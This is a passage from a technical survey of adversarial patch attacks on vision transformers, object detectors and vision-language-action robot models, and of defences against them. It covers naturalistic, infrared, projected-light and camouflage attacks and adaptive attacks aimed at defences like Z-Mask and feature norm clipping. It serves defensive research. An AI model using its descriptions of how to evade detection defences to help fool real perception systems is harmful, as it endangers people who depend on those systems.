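$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

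The model computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v, with d numbers in each query and key. The score s is high if token i's query matches token j's key. The second formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and o is the resulting update for token i.

*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes how an attacker can exploit this by making the queries of all tokens match one key inside the adversarial patch. Suppose an image has 196 tokens with equal scores, so each gets about 0.5% of the weight. If the patch raises one token's score by 8 for every query, that token's weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or 94%. One tile then supplies nearly all of the update for the whole image. Patches that covered 0.5% of the picture, roughly one tile in 196, reduced some vision transformers' ImageNet accuracy to as little as 0%. The attacks also reduced the mAP of DETR,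 a transformer-based detector, to less than 3% on COCO.

This causes three difficulties for defences like Z-Mask and ACAT:

- **The damage may not require long feature vectors.** The exponential in the attention weights does much of the amplifying, so a value vector of ordinary length can dominate the update.
- **The influence can spread in the first layer.** In a standard vision transformer, the first attention layer already connects every token to every other, so ACAT would have to delete the patch's features before that layer.
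- **Clean images can contain outliers.** Some vision transformers produce a few tokens with very large norms even when there is no attack. A defence that treats a large norm as suspicious could raise false alarms on these images or mask harmless areas.

A defence based on token statistics is still possible. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) proposes one for classifiers, on the premise that tokens from an adversarial patch differ statistically from the rest. The defence picks out the unusual tokens and randomly transforms them, without any training. The paper reports accuracy within 2–3% of the clean level against four patch attacks on two pretrained transformers, ViT-Base-16 and DINOv2. However, developers need some idea of the patch's size in advance, because they have to set the number of transformed tokens high enough to cover at least half of the patch.

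*ViTGuard* (2024) uses attention to detect attacks. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, first reconstructs the input. ViTGuard then compares the classifier's attention maps, and the token it uses for its final decision, between the original and the reconstruction. A large difference suggests an attack. The method can flag an attack but doesn't restore the correct label.

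There is less evidence for the defences from the earlier sections. The published tests of ACAT, FPDA and feature norm clipping discussed so far all use convolutional networks. Z-Mask's only result on a model with a transformer appears to be the one on Deformable DETR, and it can't show how Z-Mask would perform on a model that uses attention from the first layer.

### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

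A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs a robot's next movement. These models generally contain large transformers. Each movement changes the next camera image, so one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task.

In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed a printable patch that draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the object it should pick up. The attack increases the average attention weight that the tokens determining the robot's action place on the image tokens inside the patch. It also distorts the image features and weakens their match with the instruction.

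On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the vision-language-action (VLA) model OpenVLA failed 23% of the time on clean images, 50% with a random patch on 5% of the image, and 100% with the optimised patch. The attack also raised failure rates to an average of 98% on a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA and 63% on π0, another VLA model.

This paper's defence is fine-tuning, which does not act at runtime. It trains the visual encoder in a copy of OpenVLA so that the copy's attention on attacked images resembles the original's attention on the clean versions. The average failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 28.6%, even with patches re-optimised against the fine-tuned model, and was 23.5% on clean images. With a real robot arm and a printed patch, the success rate rose from 23% to 65%, compared with 72% for the original model without a patch.

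Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, report a similar method, which they say acts only during training. It raised the success rate of the same kind of arm from 23.0% to 67.4%. The paper is not independent confirmation, because both authors also worked on the other study and most of the attack results are the same. The two papers also report different failure rates for a rival defence under the same attack and on the same group of tasks, 58.6% in one and 99.8% in the other. Several numbers in one of the tables seem to be shifted by a row.

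Other work from 2026 does protect robots at runtime. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tested an activation-based defence on two VLA models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, and found one feature that became active when a patch was in view. A simple classifier, called a probe, reads an earlier or the same layer and decides whether there is an attack. If so, the defence subtracts part of the feature from every token r:

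$$\tilde h_r=h_r-g\,\lambda\,z\,d$$

Here h is the token's vector, z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and λ sets how much to remove. The gate g is 1 if the probe detects an attack and 0 otherwise.

Detection worked much better than repair. On π0.5, the probe caught 82–85% of attacked steps and raised false alarms on less than 1% of the others. The success rates over 500 runs per condition were:

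| Condition | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |

Only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is clearly larger than the random variation expected with 500 runs. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector gave 29.2% in that condition, so missed detections are not the main limit. When Horiba and colleagues suppressed the feature all the time, π0.5's success rate without an attack fell from 54.4% to 35.2%. The feature evidently carries information the robot needs, or overlaps with something that does.

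Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had more success by using attention to decide which part of the image to edit. High attention alone is a poor sign of an attack, because the gripper and the target object also attract it. Their defence, RECLAIM, therefore works as follows:

1. Find places that attract attention steadily over time.
2. Use the robot's joint angles and the camera's position to work out where the arm and gripper appear in the image, and reduce the scores there.
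3. Try several local edits on each remaining region, and run the unchanged VLA model on every edited image.
4. Keep an edit only if a different kind of edit to the same region leads to similar attention over the rest of the image.
5. Choose the best remaining edit, or leave the image alone if none qualifies. Remember successful edits and test them again as the scene changes.

RECLAIM ranks the edits by

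$$J=\frac{m_0-m_c}{m_0}+\lambda\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

The region's share of attention is m₀ before the edit and m_c after it. ΔH measures how much more certain the model becomes about the next action, and s is a scale set on normal images. The second term cannot exceed λ, so the drop in attention remains the main criterion. Step 2 protects the robot's own arm, but only the later checks protect the target object, so a wrong edit could still hide what the robot is supposed to grasp.

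Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA with 40 LIBERO tasks. Under the UADA attack, which pushes the robot's actions away from the correct ones, RECLAIM raised the success rate from 0% to 52.92%, while a faster version of PAD reached 40.83%. With the same settings, RECLAIM reached between 38% and 55% against all four attacks tested. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded about 73% of the time under UADA, though the two teams' tests may differ in patch size and placement.

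*CertVLA* (2026) runs the robot's model on many masked copies of each image to obtain a formal guarantee. Repeated runs of a large model take time. RECLAIM, which also needs them to compare its edits, took an average of 549 milliseconds per control step, or fewer than two decisions a second. That may be enough for slow work at a table, but an arm that has to catch a moving object needs a faster defence.

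## Which kinds of physical attack do the defences miss?

Each defence relies on some property that ordinary adversarial patches tend to have. An attack without that property can get through even if its maker didn't know about the defence. The table lists the main properties and, for each, some attacks that are likely to have little of it.

| Property | Defences that look for it | Attacks with little of it |
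|---|---|---|
| Sharp texture | LGS | Smooth patches, infrared patches, shadows |
| High entropy | Jedi | Pictures of flowers, infrared patches |
| Compact shape | SAC, NAPGuard, SentiNet | Patterned clothes, camouflage over a whole car |
| Strong activations | Z-Mask, ACAT, FPDA | Patches optimised to keep activations low |
| Similarity to known patches | SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | New styles of patch |
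| Difference from clean images | NutNet, DIFFender | Possibly patches made with image generators |

NutNet and DIFFender, which rely on models of clean images, should detect a patch more easily if it looks unfamiliar, but SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which were trained on example patches, should detect it less easily.

### Naturalistic patches

Zheng and colleagues compared six defences on five attacks from their APDE benchmark. T-SEA and AdvPatch optimise the pixels directly, and TC-EGA uses a generator to make a texture that works from several angles. GNAP and DM-NAP search a pretrained image generator's possible outputs for a naturalistic patch, here a picture of a dog, that fools the detector. The table gives the undefended average precision (AP) for detecting people and each defence's effect on it.

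| Attack | AP, no defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet | DIFFender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +19.73 | +42.64 | +36.98 | +31.46 | +11.01 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +23.45 | +40.47 | +34.47 | +38.43 | +17.70 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | +19.91 | +23.79 | +28.37 | +35.75 | +15.57 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +2.00 | +7.78 | +9.67 | +7.02 | −5.97 |
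| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +0.93 | +2.78 | +13.36 | +10.09 | +0.85 |

The gains against naturalistic patches are small partly because the attacks are weak and leave little to recover. Clean scores in the benchmark range from 81 to 97 depending on the detector, so GNAP lowers the score by at most 24 points, while T-SEA lowers it by at least 44. PAD's gain of 9.67 points against GNAP may therefore be a decent result.

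That explanation does not apply to SAC. Its pooled mask IoU on GNAP was 0.07%, so it barely marked the patches. Yet its final AP of 73.47 on GNAP is the highest of its five scores. A reader who saw only the defended scores would wrongly conclude that GNAP was the attack SAC stopped best.

GNAP was far stronger in Wang and colleagues' tests of APEX, where it cut YOLOv3's mAP to 22.52. LGS raised that to 41.64, SAC to 45.63 and Jedi to 54.21. But SAC and Jedi rarely located naturalistic patches. Jedi's masks overlapped the DM-NAP patches by more than half only 4.91% of the time, yet Jedi raised YOLOv3's mAP on them from 23.29 to 70.34. A partial mask can weaken a patch, but such a large gain is hard to explain when the masks are so poor.

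Neither comparison includes Z-Mask. Zheng and colleagues tested it separately on a dog-shaped patch and a cartoon-patterned one, with AP scores of 70.06 and 64.23, but without scores for the undefended model, these don't show how much it helped. Rossolini and colleagues found that weaker patches over-activate a network less, so Z-Mask might well miss a weak naturalistic patch.

### Why unfamiliar patches get through

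A common explanation for these misses is that a naturalistic patch's fine detail, or high-frequency content, resembles its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference. They argue that the defences fail because the patches' overall appearance is unfamiliar. To measure this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images, a and b:

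$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)^{1/2}\big)$$

A pretrained network turns each image into a feature vector. For each set, μ is the mean of those vectors and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two sets have the same mean and covariance, the FID is 0.

Zheng and colleagues measured the distances between types of patch made on Faster R-CNN. The three unnatural types were 57 to 75 from one another, while the natural-looking patches, which were pictures of dogs, were 149 to 173 from all three. The dog pictures were also farther from clean images (156 and 159) than the unnatural patches were (91 to 127). So a patch that looks natural to a person isn't necessarily close to the clean images a defence has learned from. This may be why NutNet's masks fitted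 the natural-looking GNAP patches better than the T-SEA patches, with pooled IoUs of 39% and 18%.

An exception in the same data supports their explanation. The TC-EGA patches made on YOLOv2 don't look natural, but their distances from the other two unnatural types were large, at 142 to 163. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2's AP was only 47.48 against TC-EGA, compared with 72.87 against T-SEA, so how unusual a patch was seems to have mattered more than whether it looked natural.

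The evidence is limited. For patches made on Deformable DETR, T-SEA was almost as far from TC-EGA (97) as from DM-NAP (107). The explanation also applies mainly to defences that learn from data. LGS and Jedi measure fixed properties of the image, so a smooth or ordinary-looking picture can stay below their thresholds whether or not it is familiar.

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on APDE but kept AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks designed for clothing, out of the training data. AP changed as follows:

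| Attack | In training? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GNAP | Yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

Across seven attacks and three defences, the average gain was 15.09 points. The median was only about 8, as SAC's 67-point gain on AdvCloak raises the average. Ad-YOLO gained 29 points on AdvTshirt but only 4 on AdvCloak, so training on many patches doesn't guarantee protection against a new one.

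The choice of training set also matters. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on GAP, an older collection with 25 types of patch, and it reached 63.19 on AdvCloak and 45.06 on AdvTshirt. Training on APDE gave better results on both, but APDE has about ten times as many images and more types of patch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still lists patches unlike the training data among the weaknesses of current defences.

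### Size, shape, number and goal

Large patches are easier to find but do more harm, as the APDE results showed earlier. Very small patches are harder to find, and SAC completely failed to locate those smaller than 32 × 32 pixels in tests by Wang and colleagues.

A patch also appears smaller from farther away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* explains that neighbouring colours then blend together, which destroys fine patterns and weakens the attack. The paper therefore builds the patch from larger areas of uniform colour. Using larger areas to gain range would probably also remove some of the sharp texture that LGS needs.

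A patch's shape may have little effect on whether defences miss it. In a test of nine defences, all nine scored lowest on AdvCloak, which is rectangular. NAPGuard's AP was 52.21 on AdvCloak, 78.54 on square T-SEA patches, and between 74 and 77 on round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches. Zheng and colleagues say that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches than on squares and rectangles because it marks patches with rectangular boxes. However, each shape came from a different attack, so the differences in score may be due to the attacks instead.

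Adding patches reduced detection performance only slightly. When Zheng and colleagues used three T-SEA patches instead of one, YOLOv3's AP fell from 87.42 to 82.09 with NutNet and from 86.57 to 81.31 with PAD. It fell by about the same amount without a defence, from 32.20 to 27.14, so the extra patches made the attack a little stronger without noticeably weakening the defences.

Appearing attacks were easier for the best defences to stop. PAD and NutNet reduced the false "person" AP to 0 on all six detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, and NAPGuard kept it at about 1 or below. SAC left it at 18.23 on YOLOv2 and at 24.07 on YOLOv3, compared with 23.36 on YOLOv3 without a defence. However, the test used a single attack on images without people, so a defence that blacked out the entire picture would also have reduced the AP to 0.

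### Printed patches at different distances and angles

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the angle (from −90° to 90°) and the light (five levels). They took an average of 18 frames per patch, which is too few to cover every combination well.

Average precision (AP) rose from about 60% to 85% with distance, as the patches became less effective. Defences did worst within 30° of head-on, where the patch is most visible and AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles. At 90° a flat patch is almost invisible, so a high score there is not evidence that the defence works. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences' results.

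Most defences that had done well on digital patches also did well here, but PAD fell behind many others. It found the patches but often marked the people as well, so the detector missed them. PAD locates patches by how much they differ from their surroundings, and a person in front of a plain wall probably differs as much as a patch does.

Wang and colleagues saw the same problem with their own printed patch. From one metre away, the patch fooled undefended YOLOv4 27.62% of the time. PAD reduced this to 15.38%, partly because it covered people's bodies, while Jedi reduced it to 3.56%. SAC made no difference with any of the five detectors at either distance.

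An attack this weak makes every defence look better than it is. From three metres, attacks succeeded 19–23% of the time with SAC running, but SAC had done nothing to lower that rate. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, DisPatch reduced the success rate to a similar level from 80–100%.

The test of APEX in different lighting has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues give an undefended success rate only for the hallway, so the balcony and outdoor results can't show how much APEX helped. From three metres, the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 with APEX was 1.86% in the hallway (200 lux), 3.98% on the balcony (1,000 lux) and 3.21% outdoors (10,000 lux). The rate was slightly higher with patterned clothing, at 6.28% for stripes and 6.97% for checks, compared with 3.95% for a black shirt.

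### Infrared patches

A thermal camera records heat, so an attacker has to change how warm an object appears. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues did this with a board of light bulbs. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) describes a simpler method that uses a patch of insulating material, which takes half an hour to make. The patch fooled pedestrian and vehicle detectors more than 90% of the time in physical tests.

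Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, but patches designed for thermal cameras can't contain much fine detail, because heat spreads and the cameras have low resolution. The HotCold Block, for example, has nine cells that are each either warm or cold. By Jedi's formula, a region with only two brightness values has an entropy of at most 1, compared with a maximum of 8 for an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels. Camera noise would raise the block's entropy slightly, but it would still be low.

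In digital tests on YOLOv3, Wang and colleagues used two other infrared attacks, the bulb board and clothing with a pattern like a QR code. "Located" is the share of patches that a defence's mask overlapped by more than half.

| Defence | mAP, bulbs | mAP, QR code | Located, bulbs | Located, QR code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 31.44 | 18.43 | – | – |
| LGS | 52.71 | 43.23 | – | – |
| Jedi | 45.32 | 38.86 | 27% | 19% |
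| SAC | 59.48 | 47.89 | 20% | 16% |
| PAD | 53.41 | 48.97 | 51% | 45% |
| APEX | 72.43 | 61.52 | 71% | 66% |

All the defences helped, but Jedi helped least, as its reliance on entropy would suggest. The tests didn't include physical infrared patches because those need extra equipment. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) extends DIFFender to infrared images and reports strong protection in digital and physical settings.

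Retraining the detector may be simpler. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) trained YOLOv5 on images with random patches and taught it to label the patches too. This raised AP under a simulated HCB attack from 0.36 to 0.76, close to the 0.81 the detector reached with random noise patches. AP on clean images also rose, from 0.92 to 0.94. They concluded that infrared patches were less effective than researchers had believed.

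*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an infrared attack using a pattern of smooth, curved cold patches that one person can wear without a new optimisation for each pose or scene. The attack succeeded in 92.59% of physical tests, and the paper reports that defences based on image restoration had difficulty removing the pattern. There appears to be no published test of Z-Mask or ACAT on infrared patches.

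### Projected light and shadows

An attacker who uses light doesn't need to touch the target and can switch the attack off. In *SLAP* (2020), a projector shines a pattern onto a stop sign so that an approaching vehicle fails to detect the sign. The attack bypassed SentiNet, which is designed to detect a small region of high saliency, because the light can cover much more of the sign. Chou and colleagues had already found that when they made a patch more transparent, it fell below SentiNet's detection threshold but still fooled the classifier very often.

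*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack with fluorescent ink, which is invisible on a traffic sign until the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it. Its tests include five existing defences. Other attacks use near-infrared light, which people can't see at any stage but ordinary camera sensors can detect. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% with an altered traffic sign at almost all the camera positions tested.

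PhySense has also been tested against projected patterns. It doesn't need to locate the lit area, but it can't defend against a projection that completely hides the object from the detector.

Shadows could be even harder to spot. In a simple model, a shadow multiplies every pixel value in an area by some factor s below 1:

$$x'=s\,x\quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla x'=s\,\nabla x$$

The differences between neighbouring pixels, ∇x, shrink by the same factor, so LGS would find less texture inside the shadow than before. Only the shadow's edge might stand out, but ordinary shadows have edges too, so an alarm based on shadow edges would go off constantly.

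Shadow attacks become less effective in dim surroundings, according to *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023). *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022) points out that the attacker also has to hold a piece of cardboard near the target, where people may notice it. There seems to be no published test of a runtime defence against adversarial shadows.

### Camouflage on vehicles

Vehicle camouflage can cover an entire car, so it keeps working as the camera moves around the car. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found full coverage more effective than partial coverage, though a printed vinyl wrap costs $2,000 or more. In *CNCA*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to generate natural-looking camouflage from a text prompt, with attack results close to those of more conspicuous designs.

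Researchers have tested these attacks quite thoroughly. *FCA* (2021) used the CARLA driving simulator. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) wrapped 1:12 scale models of an Audi in printed patterns and took 4,032 photos of them in sunlight, shadow and darkness. These tests compare camouflages with each other and don't include defences.

Masking would work poorly against full camouflage even if the defence found every pixel of it, because blacking out the pattern would also black out the car. Clothes covered in an adversarial pattern pose the same problem for detecting people. A defence could instead try to weaken the pattern's effect without removing it, as feature norm clipping does, or use evidence that paint can't change, such as distance measurements from another sensor. No published work appears to test a runtime defence on full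 vehicle camouflage, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work.

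## Can an attacker who knows the defence defeat it?

Most of the attackers discussed so far optimised their patches against a model with no defence. An attacker who has read a defence's paper and can run its code can include the defence in the optimisation, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence's score on a fixed set of patches is weak evidence of how well it would withstand such an attack.

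The attacker also has the easier task. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Experiments can't show that, so the evidence for a defence's robustness depends on how strong the attacks tried against it were.

### When the attacker's search fails but the defence is weak

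An attacker usually finds a patch by following the gradient. If one step of the defence has no useful gradient, the search stalls and the defence looks strong, even though harmful patches still exist.

Z-Mask's final mask is a step of this kind. It blacks out a pixel if the soft mask's value is above 0.5. A small change to the patch might lower that value from 0.93 to 0.91, which is progress for the attacker, but the pixel stays black and the model's output stays the same. The gradient through this step is zero, so a naive attack can't use it to improve the patch.

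Athalye and colleagues call such effects obfuscated gradients. The cause may be a step that isn't differentiable, randomness in the defence, or a computation so long that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. Testers can often get round these obstacles. They can run the real defence but calculate the gradient through a smooth approximation of it, average the gradient over many random draws, or reformulate the problem. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose developers claimed, without formal proof, that they would withstand a fully informed attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

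They also list five warning signs that an attack has failed because of its gradients:

- One large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the model works better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds successful attacks that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Even unlimited changes don't always succeed.

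Each of these is suspicious because an attacker with more information or freedom can always do what a more restricted attacker does. The last two are easy to check in patch attacks. Testers can enlarge the patch step by step, and a patch that covers the whole picture should always fool the model.

But passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although some defences with misleading gradients show none of the signs.

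Nor is it enough for a paper to include an adaptive attack. Almost no defence papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced some adaptive attack, and got past every one. They needed no new techniques. Often, the original testers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have beaten all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. Four of their principles are useful for judging the tests below:

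1. Attack the whole defended system, including any step that cleans the image first.
2. Choose an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to success. Otherwise, even a perfect search may end with a harmless result.
3. Search for long enough, and try more than one search method.
4. Start with a simple attack, and add extra terms only if it fails.

Both of these studies deal with small changes to a model's input rather than printed patches, so their reasoning applies to patch defences but their success rates don't. Some newer papers on patch defences still don't test adaptive attacks. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) proposes masking the pixels behind a classifier's most influential concepts. It acknowledges that an informed attacker might manipulate those concepts, but leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

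### Why evading Z-Mask might weaken an attack

The case for activation-based defences doesn't depend on blocking the attacker's search. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A patch can do serious harm only if it causes over-activation.
2. To evade a defence that looks for over-activation, the attacker has to reduce it.
3. Evading the defence therefore makes the attack weaker.

If both premises hold, knowing about the defence doesn't help an attacker much, because any patch is either easy for the defence to find or nearly harmless. This is a better argument than saying the gradient is difficult for an attacker to use, because it is based on what every successful patch has to do.

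The first premise remains unproven, because the earlier experiments with low-activation patches showed only a correlation between over-activation and harm.

Rossolini and colleagues write that the earlier approach, adding up the excess in a single layer, has proved ineffective against attackers who know about it. They expect Z-Mask to do better because it combines several layers, so a patch would have to look ordinary in all of them at once and still change the model's output.

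### Two attacks aimed at Z-Mask

To test this, Rossolini and colleagues designed one attack on the mask and another on the alarm. The attack on the mask, Adv-Mask, solves

$$\hat\delta_\alpha=\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-(1-\alpha)\,L_{BCE}(\tilde M,\bar M)+\alpha\,L_{Adv}(f(\tilde x),y)\big]$$

Here x̃ is the image with the patch δ, M̃ is Z-Mask's soft mask and M̄ is the true mask. The first term rewards a patch for making the mask wrong, either by leaving the patch visible or by covering other parts of the scene. The second rewards it for degrading the model's output. When α is 1, this is an ordinary attack, and when α is 0, the attacker tries only to make the mask wrong. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

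The other attack, Adv-Flag, replaces the mask term with one that pushes the detection score d below the threshold λ₀. If the attack succeeds, Z-Mask does not mask the image, so the model receives the whole patch.

On the segmentation model DDRNet, neither attack damaged the defended model more than ordinary patches did. mIoU was highest at the settings where Z-Mask missed every patch, so the undetected patches did little or no harm. MaskNet, which was tested only against the attack on the mask, lost more performance at some values of α.

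These results match the argument's prediction, but the attacks were weaker than they could have been. To save time, Rossolini and colleagues optimised the adaptive patches for 50 passes over 100 images, compared with 150 passes for the ordinary patches in the main test, even though adaptive patches are harder to optimise.

The objective also matches the attacker's goal imperfectly. As printed, L_Adv measures the harm to the model on the unmasked image, and neither term measures the output after masking, which determines whether the attack succeeds. A patch that stays partly visible after masking and still causes damage would be a success for the attacker, but this search could find it only indirectly.

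A further weakness appears in the gradient of the mask term. If v is the input to the sigmoid that produces M̃ at a pixel, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{BCE}}{\partial v}=\tilde M-\bar M$$

before averaging over the image. Inside the patch, M̄ is 1. Where Z-Mask is confident that it has found the patch, with M̃ at 0.99, the gradient has a size of only 0.01. Where Z-Mask has already missed the patch, with M̃ at 0.01, the size is 0.99. The search therefore gets most of its guidance from pixels that no longer need attention.

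The defence term, which targets the alarm, has the same problem with images. In the ordinary attack, Rossolini and colleagues rescaled each term's gradient before combining the gradients. If they also did this here, the defence term would keep its overall strength, but the same pixels and images would still dominate it.

The choice of model may also make Z-Mask look more robust than it is. The main paper shows these attacks on DDRNet, the segmentation model that ordinary patches had harmed least, and puts the results for the other networks in a supplement. These limitations make the failure of the two attacks only modest evidence of robustness, though they do not show that a better attack would succeed.

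### Adaptive attacks in the APDE benchmark

In the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues independently tested Z-Mask on object detectors. For Z-Mask and four other defences, they repeated the adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced those defences, rather than designing new ones as they did for the rest.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Result, as Zheng and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
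| SAC | Repeated from the original paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Repeated from the original paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Repeated from the original paper | Less affected than NutNet |
| Z-Mask | Repeated from the original paper | Hard to evade |
| Jedi | Repeated from the original paper | Hard to evade |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Adds the defence's output to the attacker's objective | More vulnerable than PAD |
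| LGS | Makes the patch smoother | More easily bypassed than Z-Mask or Jedi |
| PAD | Makes the patch resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

Zheng and colleagues published the scores as a chart without exact figures, so the broad pattern is more reliable than small differences.

Their explanation for Z-Mask and Jedi is that effective patches tend to cause over-activation and have high entropy, so suppressing either property weakens the attack. This is reasonable, but repeating the developers' own attack mostly checks whether their result holds on other models, and any weakness in that attack's objective carries over to the new test.

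A defence that is hard to evade may still protect poorly. In APDE's main test, where attacks did not account for the defence, Z-Mask's worst score was already so low that an adaptive attack could hardly lower it further. For classifiers, however, there is some evidence that Jedi can be evaded. *IAP* (2025) reports high success rates for a barely visible patch against six defences, including Jedi and SAC.

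PAD's result is harder to trust. Zheng and colleagues couldn't trace gradients through PAD's use of Segment Anything, so they attacked it indirectly, by requiring the patch to blend in with its surroundings. That requirement limits which patterns the attacker can use and may itself weaken the patch. They conclude that PAD is robust partly because its complexity makes the attack hard to optimise. Athalye and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this difficulty should prompt a search for a better attack rather than confidence in the defence. The same applies to DIFFender, whose resistance Zheng and colleagues attribute to the randomness of its diffusion model. Their chart therefore shows which defences withstood these particular attacks, and PAD and DIFFender may have done so only because attacks on them are hard to optimise.

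### Larger patches against feature norm clipping

Zhang and colleagues' study of adversarial clothes provides the clearest evidence against an activation-based defence. They first asked whether the protection from feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps the length of feature vectors, depends on patch size.

They put square patches on the people in the INRIA photographs and ran Faster R-CNN with and without FNC. The usual patch had sides equal to 20% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. They enlarged it in steps to 1.5 times that side length, or 2.25 times the area. For someone whose box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch would grow from 13% of the box to 30%. Every patch had 300 × 300 adjustable pixels, so enlarging the patch gave the attacker more area but no more values to optimise.

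At the usual patch size, FNC raised the detector's average precision (AP) on people from 37.30 to above 53, even against adaptive patches, which the attacker had optimised against the defended detector. As the patches grew, AP stayed above 60 for those made without regard to FNC but dropped quickly for adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the usual width, the defended detector did no better against an adaptive patch than the undefended detector did against an ordinary one.

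FNC copes with enlarged ordinary patches and with adaptive patches of the usual size. It fails only when patches are both adaptive and enlarged, so testing either change alone would miss the failure.

One likely reason is that a large patch with strong activations raises FNC's cap. It also covers more positions, and many clipped vectors that all point the wrong way can still determine the output.

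### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues optimised the pattern on a complete outfit, because people wear shirts and trousers but rarely carry a board that covers most of their body. They rendered a 3D model of a clothed person from different angles, placed it in front of 376 background photographs, and adjusted the pattern pixel by pixel until Faster R-CNN no longer detected the person. They shifted the pattern randomly during optimisation so that it would tolerate small errors in tailoring and differences in body shape.

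Without a defence, AP on people was 88.52 when the simulated figure wore an outfit with a random pattern and 0.03 when it wore the adversarial one. None of the nine defences kept AP above 6 on the adversarial pattern, although only FNC and an adversarially trained detector were tested against a pattern aimed at them. With SAC, AP was only 48.46 even on the harmless random pattern. On a different detector, FCOS, the highest AP with any defence was 6.74 on the adversarial pattern.

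For the physical test, they printed four patterns on fabric and had each made into a shirt and trousers. They had optimised one pattern against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, one against the detector with FNC, and one against all three together.

Two people between 178 and 188 cm tall wore the clothes and turned in a circle while a camera filmed them. Zhang and colleagues took evenly spaced frames, so the test covered the front, back and sides. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector did not report a person with confidence above 0.5 in a box that overlapped the true one by more than 0.5. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded (attack success rate, ASR), averaged over the two wearers, so a lower figure means a more effective defence.

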